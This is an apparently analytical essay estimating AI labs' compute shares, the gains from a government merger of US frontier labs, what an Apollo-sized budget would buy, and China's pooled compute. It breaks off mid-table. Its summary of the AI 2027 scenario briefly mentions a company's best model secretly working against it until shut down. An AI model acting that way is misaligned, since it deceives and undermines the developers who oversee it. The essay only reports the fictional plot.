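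In the newest forecast for the two biggest labs, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. He gave it in an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. In the spring, other forecasters had predicted 5 to 6 gigawatts for each lab. If the labs' new hardware provides about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, as the GB200 does, each will have 5.4 million to 6.7 million H100e.

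Patel also thinks the two labs are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026. The world's running stock is growing by about 26 million H100e this year, and 30% of that, plus the 2.9 million the two labs already had, comes to 10.7 million. This is almost the same as the total for two labs with 5 gigawatts each. It may not be an independent check, since the 30% and the 5 gigawatts both come from Patel, who was probably thinking of gigawatts.

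Anthropic has probably caught up with OpenAI or come close. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

SpaceXAI has been renting out chips while building more. Without Colossus 1, it had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026. The deal with Google takes away another 280,000, but Colossus 2 is still expanding, so one million is a reasonable round figure. For DeepMind and Meta's lab, the simplest assumption is that their compute grew as fast as the world's stock of AI compute.

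| | End of 2025 (H100e) | End of 2026, rough estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 5.4–6.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 5.5–6.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 4.1 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 2.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 1 million |
| All five labs | 6.1 million | 18.6–21 million |
| World compute running | 16 million | 42 million |
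| Merged share | 38% | 44–50% |
| Gain from merging | 3.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

The least well-supported estimates for 2026 are those for DeepMind and Meta. DeepMind could easily have grown more slowly than the table assumes, because Google has been supplying so many chips to Anthropic. If DeepMind only doubled, to 3.2 million H100e, the merged share would be about two percentage points lower. If chips were installed more slowly, the world total would be smaller and the merged share higher.

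The labs' share would probably be higher if measured by capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are much better at running them. OpenAI and Anthropic acquired or rented an unusually large part of their hardware recently, so they should have benefited more than most.

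### What happens if two labs keep pulling ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's compute without any help from a government. In May Epoch AI illustrated where this could lead. Suppose the top two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 33% faster than the world does, for instance by quadrupling each year while the world triples. Their share after *t* years is then

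share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

which gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. Epoch AI rounds this to about 80% within five years.

It calls the illustration naive, but growth in 2026 has been faster than the illustration assumed. On the estimates above, the two labs' share rose from 18% to between 26% and 32% in a year, so their compute grew at least 40% faster than the world's.

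Patel expects the two labs to take 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027 and to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. The second prediction would require their share of new compute to rise after 2027. If the world's running stock grows 2.6-fold again in 2027 and the two labs take 45% of the new compute, they will have about 39% of the total at the end of that year. To hold more than half by the end of 2028, they would need about 57% of the compute added that year.

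They could perhaps afford it, because they earn more from a chip than almost anyone else. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel put the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. A company with less popular models can often make more by renting its chips to Anthropic than by using them, which is presumably why SpaceX did so. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's was growing faster still. Lenders also seem willing to help. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a partnership between Broadcom and two investment firms that should finance more than 20 gigawatts for the two labs by the end of 2028.

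But long contracts tie up much of the world's cloud capacity, and Patel doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell the labs 70% or 80% of new compute at close to current prices. The labs might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt. They could also lose revenue if regulation or their own caution kept their best models off the market, as Patel thinks had already begun to happen in 2026.

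Once the top labs use most of the world's compute, they also can grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI estimates that for compute to keep quadrupling after that point, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A share of 80% in 2030 or 2031 is therefore possible, but it would take several years of extraordinary spending. A share nearer half looks easier to defend.

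For a national project, this trend raises the merged share and lowers the gain. When the top two labs are the same size, the gain from merging all five is

gain = 2 + 2 × (compute of the other three ÷ compute of the top two)

As the top two grow relative to the other three, the last term shrinks and the gain falls towards 2. If one of the two also pulls ahead of the other, it falls further, towards 1. At the end of 2025 the other three labs had about a quarter of the compute that the top two did not use. If they keep that proportion, the figures are as follows:

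| Share of the top two labs | Share of all five, merged | Gain if the top two are equal | Gain if the leader is twice the size of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 55% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 70% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 85% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

This effect barely showed in 2026. The top two labs' combined share rose sharply, but Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, so the largest lab's share of the five-lab total grew only from 28% to about 30%. Whether the gain from merging falls quickly in the next few years depends mostly on whether the two labs continue to hold similar amounts of compute.

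The number of companies a government would need to merge also falls. At the end of 2025, a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have held 18% of the world's compute, less than half of what all five labs held. If the two reached 80%, adding DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI would add only five percentage points. Taking over the cloud companies' chips would also add little, because the two labs would already be using most of them.

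## How does AI 2027 get from 20% to 50%, and which American chips would stay outside?

In *AI 2027*, the leading company goes from 20% to 50% of the world's AI compute by taking over about two-thirds of what the other American frontier labs use. The same merger in late 2026 would raise its share to only about 36%. The remaining chips would stay outside the project mainly because of money, contracts and security. Distance between data centres and differences between chips are smaller obstacles than they seem.

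### The merger in the story

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues imagine how AI might develop from mid-2025. The leading developer is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By August 2027 its AI systems do most of its research, and White House officials draw up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead comes under threat. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect a political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resist, though they think the government might buy them off.

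The story then splits into two endings, and the merger comes in the more cautious one. OpenBrain discovers that its best model has been working against it, shuts the model down and goes back to a weaker one, so it loses much of its lead over China. In November 2027 the president negotiates with the other American companies. Their leaders distrust OpenBrain's safety record and want to keep some power, so they accept a mild form of nationalisation in return for places in the project. The president then uses the act to close the AI projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to it.

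Legally, this relies mostly on the companies' consent. They bring no lawsuits and accept token payments, and their leaders and many of their staff join a new organisation under a committee of executives and officials. Their consent avoids the main weakness of the Defense Production Act, which is that it gives the government no clear power to force such a sale.

The shareholders' reasons for agreeing are less clear. The transfer would be about 30 million H100e if the world has 100 million, as Dean forecasts for the end of 2027. At Dean's 2027 cost of $15,000 per H100e, those chips would cost $450 billion, not counting the data centres to house them. Some of the sellers also have few chips of their own to sell. Anthropic rents its chips, so it could hand over its rental contracts, but Amazon and Google would have to accept the new customer.

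The real race is also closer than the one in AI 2027, where OpenBrain's rivals start three to nine months behind. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that compute was growing mostly as it had predicted, but that the top American companies were only zero to two months apart. A company nine months behind might well sell, but one that is two months behind may expect to take the lead soon. The president would also have trouble deciding which lab should be the buyer.

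### Do the shares add up?

Dean's forecast, which the scenario relies on, divides the world's compute at the end of 2027 in two ways.

| | Share by owner | Share by user |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company (OpenAI, for illustration) | 6% | 20% |
| Anthropic | none listed | 11% |
| xAI | 9% | 12% |
| Google (by user, frontier AI only) | 18% | 16% |
| Meta (by user, frontier AI only) | 9% | 6% |
| Microsoft | 18% | none listed |
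| Amazon | 18% | none listed |
| Other American companies | 9% | 11% |
| **All American** | **87%** | **76%** |
| China | 8% | 13% |
| Rest of the world | 5% | 11% |

The five labs use 65% of the world's AI compute, with 20% at the leader and 45% at the other four. To reach 50%, the leader must take 30 of the others' 45 points, or two-thirds, which fits the story's "most of their compute". The story has five trailing companies and the forecast has four, but the fifth would have to be one of the other American companies, which together use 11%, so it would probably be small.

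The totals for the United States are harder to reconcile. A footnote in *AI 2027* gives the country about 70% of the world's compute, but the project can easily integrate only 50 of those 70 percentage points. The shares of the American owners Dean lists add up to 87%. Counting by location instead of by owner does not explain the gap, because Dean expects 50 of the 60 gigawatts that AI will draw worldwide, or 83%, to be in the United States.

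Counting compute by user instead of by owner explains most of the drop from 87% to 70%. In the forecast, foreign companies own 13% of the world's compute but foreign users have 24%, so foreigners must rent at least 11 points from American owners. That leaves American users with 76%. The last six points may come from Dean's estimates for the end of 2024, which give American users 68%. That figure could easily have been rounded to 70% and carried forward.

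How much American compute stays outside the project depends on which American total is used. If the country has 70% of the world's AI compute, a project with 50% leaves out 20 percentage points. If American companies own 87%, it leaves out 37 points, of which the trailing labs keep 15, other American companies use 11 and foreign customers rent 11.

The forecast has some smaller inconsistencies. Dean assumes that xAI uses exactly the chips it owns, but gives it 9% as an owner and 12% as a user. The forecast also gives Meta 6% as a user, though devoting 80% of its 9% to frontier AI would make it 7%. Correcting both raises the fraction that the leader must take from 67% to 70%. The forecast gives the leader 20% in one place and 15–20% in another. A footnote in the scenario gives OpenBrain 100 million H100e in September 2027, which is surely a slip, since that is Dean's figure for the whole world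 three months later.

A more serious problem is that Dean may overestimate how much of Google's and Meta's hardware goes to their labs. He assumes that Google will devote 90% of its chips to frontier AI by the end of 2027 and Meta 80%, up from about 30% at each in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that both shares were roughly half at the end of 2025, and Google expected its cloud business to use just over half of its AI computing in 2026. If the two labs still get about half of their companies' chips in 2027, the trailing labs' total falls from 45 percentage points to 36, and the leader would have to take 84% of that total to reach 50%.

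### Scattered sites

The usual way to train one model at several sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. After each step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model and average them. The links between sites must carry a lot of data, and every site has to wait for the slowest one.

Developers already train single models across several sites. Google did so with the first Gemini models, according to technical notes titled *multicluster training*, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another example. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training sets) across two data centres about 1,000 km apart. To keep the delay between sites from slowing training, it sent data in pieces while the chips kept computing.

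Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run. It would link 23 new data centres, built beside American gas power plants, with 4,800 km of optical fibre. The data centres would hold about 9 million H100e in total, nearly half of what the five leading labs probably have in late 2026.

The design works because very large models learn from very large batches of data. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and the sites would need less than a quarter of a second to exchange their results. Even if the chips did nothing during each exchange, a 100-day training run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

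But the links would need to carry 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. A merged project would inherit data centres that competing companies had put wherever they could get land and power, and few of those data centres would have such links. Fibre is cheap, but getting permits to lay it across a dozen states takes a long time. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get enough power, because each link is one more thing that can fail.

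Newer methods need much less network capacity. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method in which separate groups of chips train their own copies of the model. At each step, a group sends only one twenty-fourth of its copy to a central program, which merges the updates it has received without waiting for slower groups. In simulations with eight data centres, this cut the required capacity from 198 gigabits a second to less than one.

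The models, which had up to 9 billion parameters, were about as good as those trained the ordinary way. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can often supply.

One of these experiments is close to what a merger would need. The team began training a small model on four groups of chips, then added up to twelve more for part of the run, as if borrowing idle machines in distant places. Adding all twelve cut training time by 38%, out of a possible 50%. With ordinary training, adding all twelve saved only 20%, and adding just one or two made training slower.

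This evidence is limited by its scale. Douillard and colleagues used thousands of real chips and simulated the failures that would occur with millions. Frontier models are probably hundreds of times larger than 12 billion parameters. The results improved relative to ordinary training as the models grew, but the method might not work the first time on a model a hundred times larger.

A project would need such methods for only part of its work. Dean expects the leading company to spend about 20% of its compute on training runs at the end of 2027, and very little of that on the initial stage, which is the hardest to divide. The rest would go to experiments, generating training data, running AI researchers and serving customers. A data centre in Ohio can run one experiment while a data centre in Texas runs another, and the two need to exchange little more than results.

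A government could in theory collect thousands of small university and office clusters, but that would take a lot of effort and add only a small part of the total compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the compute used for training over the open internet is growing about twentyfold a year but is unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade.

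### Mixed chips

The American labs use Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each maker has its own software, and the libraries that let chips exchange data do not work across makers, as *HetCCL* (2026) explains. Different chips can also produce slightly different results for the same calculation.

Splitting a single copy of a model between two makers' chips can waste much of their speed. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) combined a fast chip that was short of memory with a slower one that had twice as much. Dividing the model's layers according to speed made the fast chip run out of memory, and dividing them according to memory left it idle about 59% of the time. The pair reached only 35% of their combined speed, slower than either type alone.

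These results came from simple ways of dividing the work, and more sophisticated methods do much better. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) got up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips of four designs. Their mixed cluster beat comparable single-type clusters by up to 16%, because the researchers could give each type of chip the work that suited it. They had to write new software and check that each chip's arithmetic stayed close to that of a standard Nvidia GPU.

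Google's method avoids much of the difficulty by letting each group of chips use a single type of chip. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of TPU at once. The slowest groups were already 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added further random differences in speed. No group had to wait for another, and the model was as good as one trained with every group waiting for the rest. In principle, one group could be TPUs, another Trainium chips and a third Nvidia GPUs, but none of these experiments combined all three.

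A merged project could also leave the chips separate. Anthropic has become one of the two largest labs while using all three types, so a frontier lab can manage a mixed fleet. After a merger, OpenBrain's engineers would have to rewrite software for chips they had never used, which might waste a lot of compute in the first few months. In the scenario's Chinese project, AI agents mostly solve the same problem in about a month. That may be optimistic, but mixing chip types seems to be a reason to expect a delay, not a reason to leave some chips out permanently.

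### Security

Security concerns could keep more chips outside the project. In Google's method for training across distant sites, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, so every extra site is another place it could be stolen from. Partly for this reason, Dean expects the leading company to avoid spreading its later training over more locations.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so that stealing a model of about 10 terabytes would take more than three months. That implies a limit of about 10 megabits a second. A link of 5 gigabits a second, the fastest in Google's test across four regions, could transfer the same model in under five hours. Even the method of training across sites that uses the least bandwidth may therefore need hundreds of times more than a strict security team would allow for outside connections.

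The project could use private, encrypted lines and guard both ends, but according to the scenario's description of OpenBrain's campuses, spies might tap the cables or the junctions between them. Upgrading the buildings would also take time, and the project might need a new site altogether, as Harris and Harris thought. If a government insisted on protection against foreign intelligence services from the first day, it could use only a small part of the trailing labs' compute for its best models.

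The rest could still be useful. Older models that the public already uses need much less protection, so the project could run them at the less secure sites and keep its secure sites for research.

### Customers, contracts and other countries

Many of the trailing labs' chips already serve paying customers. If the president closed these labs' projects, OpenBrain would have to take on those customers or cut them off. Chips that kept serving customers would count towards the project's share of world compute but would add nothing to its research.

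Dean expects the share of the leading company's compute that serves outside customers to fall from 30% in 2025 to 13% in late 2027. That forecast depends on the company holding back its best models from sale. A merged project with government money could afford this, but it would lose the revenue that had paid for its chips.

Cloud customers' long contracts are another obstacle. Government orders could take priority over these contracts, but the customers affected would include banks, hospitals and defence contractors as well as start-ups. Some of them run the "critical applications" that *AI 2027* leaves outside the merger. Nobody seems to have estimated how much compute these applications use. It is probably only a few per cent of the world's total, since Dean's forecast puts the whole category of other American users at 11%.

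Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see, are technically easy to displace because their chips also suit frontier models, but displacing them would be expensive. Meta attributed much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook, and of a 30% rise for video on Instagram, to better AI recommendations. Epoch AI thinks such gains could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to the company. Meta and Google would both want compensation on that scale. If Dean is right about 2027, though, these systems and the two companies' other products will use only about 4% of the world's compute by then.

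American-owned data centres abroad would be harder to bring into the project. American companies own 87% of the world's compute in Dean's forecast, but only about 83% of AI's power demand is in the United States, so at least 4% of the world's compute is probably American-owned but located in other countries. An American court can give orders to Microsoft, but the host government controls the site and its electricity, and may have its own plans for the chips. A friendly government might cooperate in return for a role in the project.

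### How much would really move?

The table shows how large the leader would become if it received a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the trailing labs' compute. The 2025 figures use Epoch AI's median estimates, and the 2026 figures use the middle of the rough ranges given earlier. Both assume a three-month delay in installing chips.

| Portion of the trailing labs' compute that moves | Share at the end of 2025 | Share at the end of 2026 | Share at the end of 2027, on Dean's forecast | Gain from merging |
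|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15% | 20% | 1 |
| A quarter | 18% | 23% | 31% | 1.6 |
| Half | 25% | 31% | 43% | 2.1–2.3 |
| Three-quarters | 31% | 39% | 54% | 2.7–2.9 |
| All | 38% | 47% | 65% | 3.2–3.5 |

The scenario's starting point of 20% in late 2027 is plausible, because the real leader's share at the end of 2026 is 15%, close to the 14% that Dean forecast for about this time. The scenario's 50% is less plausible, because even a complete merger of the five labs in late 2026 would probably fall just short of half the world's compute. To reach 50%, the government would also have to take chips from the cloud companies' other customers.

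Given these obstacles, the project could perhaps move a quarter to a half of the trailing labs' compute to its own research within a few months, while engineers rewrote software and guards moved in. Three-quarters seems possible within a year if the companies cooperated, but even a quarter might be optimistic if they fought the merger in court.

New chips could make up some of the difference, but slowly. Suppose the project began 2027 with half of the trailing labs' compute, bringing its share of the world's compute to 31%. If it then received 70% of all new chips, and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 50% after about eight months. If it received only half of the new chips, its share would rise towards 50% but never reach it.

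## How much would a budget the size of the Manhattan Project or Apollo add?

In their peak years, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American national output and the Apollo moon programme cost 0.8%. The same fractions today would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Even the larger sum would probably raise a merged project's share of the world's AI compute by only two to four percentage points a year. Four American companies together already spend three times as much, and chipmakers cannot expand quickly, so at least half of the chips the government bought would otherwise have gone to the project's own members.

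The two budgets come from Berg and Ho, who worked out in July 2025 what a national project could buy by the end of 2027. They looked mainly for physical limits and assumed the project would have the money and political support.

### From dollars to chips

Berg and Ho start with Apollo's fraction of national output and assume that the project spends it in each of three years. They then multiply these terms:

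| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $244 billion | 0.8% of US national output |
| Three years of buying | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | A dollar buys 30% more compute each year |
| Hardware's share | 0.8 | A fifth of the money goes on other costs |
| Speed per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | An H100 working with 16-digit binary numbers |
| Length of the run | 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds | 100 days |
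| Utilisation | 0.4 | The part of the rated speed that real work reaches |
| Shorter numbers | 2 | 8-digit numbers double the speed |

The result is a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 6,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The speed per dollar implies a price of about $45,000 per H100, so a budget like Apollo's would buy the equivalent of about 4 million H100s in the first year and 17 million over three years. A budget like the Manhattan Project's would buy half as many.

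Their second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales instead of starting from the government's budget. They multiply Nvidia's revenue by the US share of the world's AI compute and write off each chip over four years, which gives $99 billion of AI hardware in the US in mid-2025. Continuing the trend adds about $230 billion a year, and by the end of 2027 the US would have about 27 million H100e. This is more than the first method's 17 million partly because it includes chips already installed, but the second method probably also assumes cheaper chips.

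Berg and Ho say that 27 million H100e could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At the 40% utilisation they assume, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. A training run of that size would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and 500 times as large as the largest done by mid-2025.

### More money or more merging?

The $230 billion a year in the second method is private money that Berg and Ho expected companies to spend anyway. The project could therefore reach 27 million H100e without new public spending, as long as it pooled most of the country's Nvidia chips. The Apollo budget is roughly the same size as this private spending, but the two aren't added together.

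In a closing note, they estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five and bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Their full estimate is about two years ahead of the trend. If the biggest training runs grow fourfold a year, two years of growth is a factor of 16, so a factor of three or four must come from something other than consolidation. Most of it probably comes from the assumption that every chip works on one run for 100 days. Dean, by comparison, expects the leading company to use only about a fifth of its compute for training runs at the end of 2027.

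The estimate of a four- to fivefold increase holds up fairly well on newer data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. The largest lab will probably have about 15% of the world's running compute at the end of 2026, so pooling all the compute in the country would give it 4.8 times as much. Merging only the five labs would give it a little over three times as much.

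### Private spending has overtaken Apollo

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had more than $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. That is 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, so their 2024 total was about $250 billion. The four companies were therefore already spending an Apollo-sized budget before Berg and Ho published.

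| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Compared with $244 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | 1.0 |
| 2025 | roughly $400 billion | 1.6 |
| 2026 (company forecasts) | $720–740 billion | 3.0 |
| 2027 (Fitzgerald's expectation) | about $1 trillion | 4.1 |

The 2025 figure is an estimate based on a wider group of companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese companies, will spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025. That implies about $465 billion in 2025.

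Only part of this money buys AI chips. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. Google put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking, and the rest into data centres. That 65% is less than the 80% Berg and Ho allow for hardware, so their budget might buy somewhat fewer chips than they calculated. But even if only two-thirds of the four companies' 2026 spending went to AI, that would be twice the Apollo budget.

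AI industry spending has also passed both historical projects as a share of the economy. In May, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, which would be about 3% of US national output, compared with 0.8% for Apollo at its peak.

### What are 27 million H100e worth now?

The answer depends on how fast the world's stock grows from the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

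| Assumption | World stock at the end of 2027 (H100e) | 27 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The stock triples each year | 180 million | 15% |
| The stock grows 2.5-fold each year | 125 million | 22% |
| Quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 135 million | 20% |
| The same, but 2027 sales follow TrendForce's spending forecast | 122 million | 22% |
| Quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year, counting only running chips | 107 million | 25% |
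| Dean's forecast from April 2025 | 100 million | 27% |

The third row is the best central estimate. It assumes that quarterly sales keep growing at Epoch AI's rate through the end of 2027, so chipmakers would sell about 33 million H100e in 2026 and 82 million in 2027. Broadcom's forecast is roughly consistent with this. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that the company's chief executive said in September that AI revenue might double in 2027. Each dollar should also buy more compute than in 2026.

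TrendForce expects the nine companies to spend 60% more in 2027. If a dollar also buys 30% more compute, sales would roughly double instead of growing 2.5-fold. The fifth row is slightly unfair to Berg and Ho, because their figure of 27 million includes all chips bought, whether or not they are running.

A project with 27 million H100e would hold about a fifth of the world's compute, roughly the share that *AI 2027* gives its leading company before any merger. Pooling American compute could produce a larger share. Berg and Ho meant the 27 million to be most of the Nvidia compute in the country, but they underestimated how much American companies would buy. If 72% of the world's chips are still in the United States at the end of 2027, the country will have about 97 million H100e, of which 77 million will be running.

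All 77 million running for 100 days at 40% utilisation would do about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2.5 times the original headline figure. No government is likely to obtain all of them, for the same reasons that many American chips stay outside the merger in *AI 2027*. But the comparison shows that a fixed number of chips quickly goes out of date as a measure of a project's strength.

### Why public money would buy little extra share

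An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processors. A government could therefore divert processor production from phones and laptops to AI, but there would be hardly any such memory or packaging to divert.

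Only three companies make most of the memory. In December 2025, a senior executive at one of them, Micron, said the gap between demand and supply was the worst in 25 years in the industry, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Demand for running models has kept the market tight, and Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that this demand is growing much faster than supply. American export policy also treats chips as scarce. To get a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, a company has to show that the sale won't reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

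Chip supply sometimes grows very fast. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, almost doubled its packaging capacity during 2025. But it probably planned this increase long in advance, and processor production starts about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. So a sudden government order in 2027 would mostly compete for chips that other buyers already wanted.

Suppose the government spends $244 billion on compute in 2027, other buyers keep their budgets, and the supply of new chips stays at 82 million H100e. With TrendForce's $1.5 trillion as a rough measure of the other buyers' spending, prices would rise by about 16%. The government would account for 14% of all spending and so get 14% of the new chips. That would be about 11.5 million H100e, or 8.5% of the world's stock at the end of the year.

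For a merged project, part of this would be an exchange among its own members, since the government would be outbidding companies that are already inside. The increase in the project's share is therefore

rise in share = chips bought × (1 − fraction the members would have got anyway) ÷ world stock

If the five merged labs would have used half of those chips anyway, the project would gain about 5.8 million H100e, or four percentage points. If the project includes all the AI compute in the United States, its members would have got 72% of the chips anyway, so it would gain 3.2 million H100e, or two points. A Manhattan-sized budget would add about half as much in each case.

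The government could gain a larger share by choosing which buyers lose chips. Priority orders might let it take chips that foreign customers had ordered, which could raise the project's share by the full 8.5 points. But some of those customers would be in allied countries that the project also needed for memory, packaging or chipmaking machines. A project that bought its own chips without merging any labs would also gain the full 8.5%, but it would still have much less compute than the largest lab.

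Renting is quicker than buying but seems to cost more. Google's deal with SpaceX works out at roughly $39,000 per H100e for a year. The nine companies TrendForce tracks will spend about $29,000, including buildings, for each H100e that chipmakers sell in 2026. At Google's price, $244 billion would rent about 6 million H100e for a year.

Over several years, public money could do more, because the government could use Title III of the Defense Production Act to help pay for new memory and packaging plants. In an earlier report, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers' plans would probably allow 100 million H100e to go to training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The project would still have to secure the extra chips for itself, or its competitors would buy many of them.

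### Electricity

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. The true figure is probably more than twice as high. With cooling, 27 million H100s would draw about 38 gigawatts. The 40% yearly improvement in chip efficiency that Berg and Ho assume lowers this to about 18.5 gigawatts. They then appear to have multiplied by the chips' 40% utilisation to get 7.4 gigawatts. But a chip that does arithmetic at 40% of its rated speed still draws most of its full power, even though it spends much of its time waiting for data.

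OpenAI's data centres have about 900 H100e per megawatt, and at that ratio 27 million H100e would need 30 gigawatts. With Nvidia's GB200, they would need about 22 gigawatts, so 18.5 gigawatts looks reasonable for a fleet with many chips from 2026 and 2027.

The larger figure weakens Berg and Ho's conclusion that electricity would not hold the project back for some time. They considered the hardest case, in which all the chips are at one site. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build, but developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. That would have been enough to cover 7.4 gigawatts, but it is less than half of 18.5 gigawatts.

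Berg and Ho also suggest expanding a site already under way, at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and taking the remaining power from nearby plants. Reaching 7.4 gigawatts this way would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, and reaching 18.5 gigawatts would take about 10% or 29%. They assume that the government could requisition this electricity under the Defense Production Act, but the act no longer allows that. The government could use priority contracts instead, though taking more than a quarter of Pennsylvania's capacity would surely meet resistance.

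Companies' sites are far smaller than this. The most powerful AI supercomputer drew about 300 megawatts in March 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record power draw for a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would reach about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2027.

Spreading the work over many sites avoids most of this problem. A merger takes over chips that already have electricity, so the project would need extra power only for the chips it bought. If those chips were as efficient as the GB200, 11.5 million H100e would need nearly 10 gigawatts. Some of that could come from the companies that had lost the chips, since their new data centres would otherwise stand partly empty. Getting the power quickly would be harder than paying for it. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 gigawatts of generating capacity at only about $8 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that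 Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### War over Taiwan, and other doubts

A government might start a national project because of a war, and Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan could stop Nvidia from supplying the hardware. TSMC has factories in Arizona and is investing in Japan and Germany, but it still makes most of its chips in Taiwan. If production in Taiwan stopped, even a very large budget would buy few new chips, and the world's stock would grow much more slowly.

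Merging would then matter far more than spending, because other companies' installed chips would be almost the only quick source of compute. A merged American project would keep most of its share at first but could lose some later, since Huawei's chips come from a separate supply chain that might keep running. Berg and Ho add that a war could make a government push harder for the project.

They also have doubts about the schedule. Developers normally work up to a much larger training run through a series of smaller ones, each of which takes time and can reveal problems that more chips won't solve. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. A project that acquired 27 million H100e in December 2027 might need many months before it was ready to use them all on one model.

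## How much would China hold if it pooled its compute?

If China had pooled all its AI compute at the end of 2025, the combined project would have held about 10% of the world's total. The figure could be as low as 5% or as high as 15%, depending mostly on whether smuggled chips and chips rented abroad count. The project would probably have had two or three times as much compute as the largest Chinese company, but only about as much as one leading American lab. China's share has probably fallen since.

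### The Chinese project in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, China starts pooling its compute in the middle of 2026, more than a year before the American merger. It has about 12% of the world's AI compute at that point, or 3 million H100e, twice as much as a year earlier. The 1.5 million H100e it added during the year came from smuggling, Chinese factories and legal imports:

| Source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
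| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 |
| Huawei 910Cs | 2 million | 800,000 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | 1 million | 250,000 |

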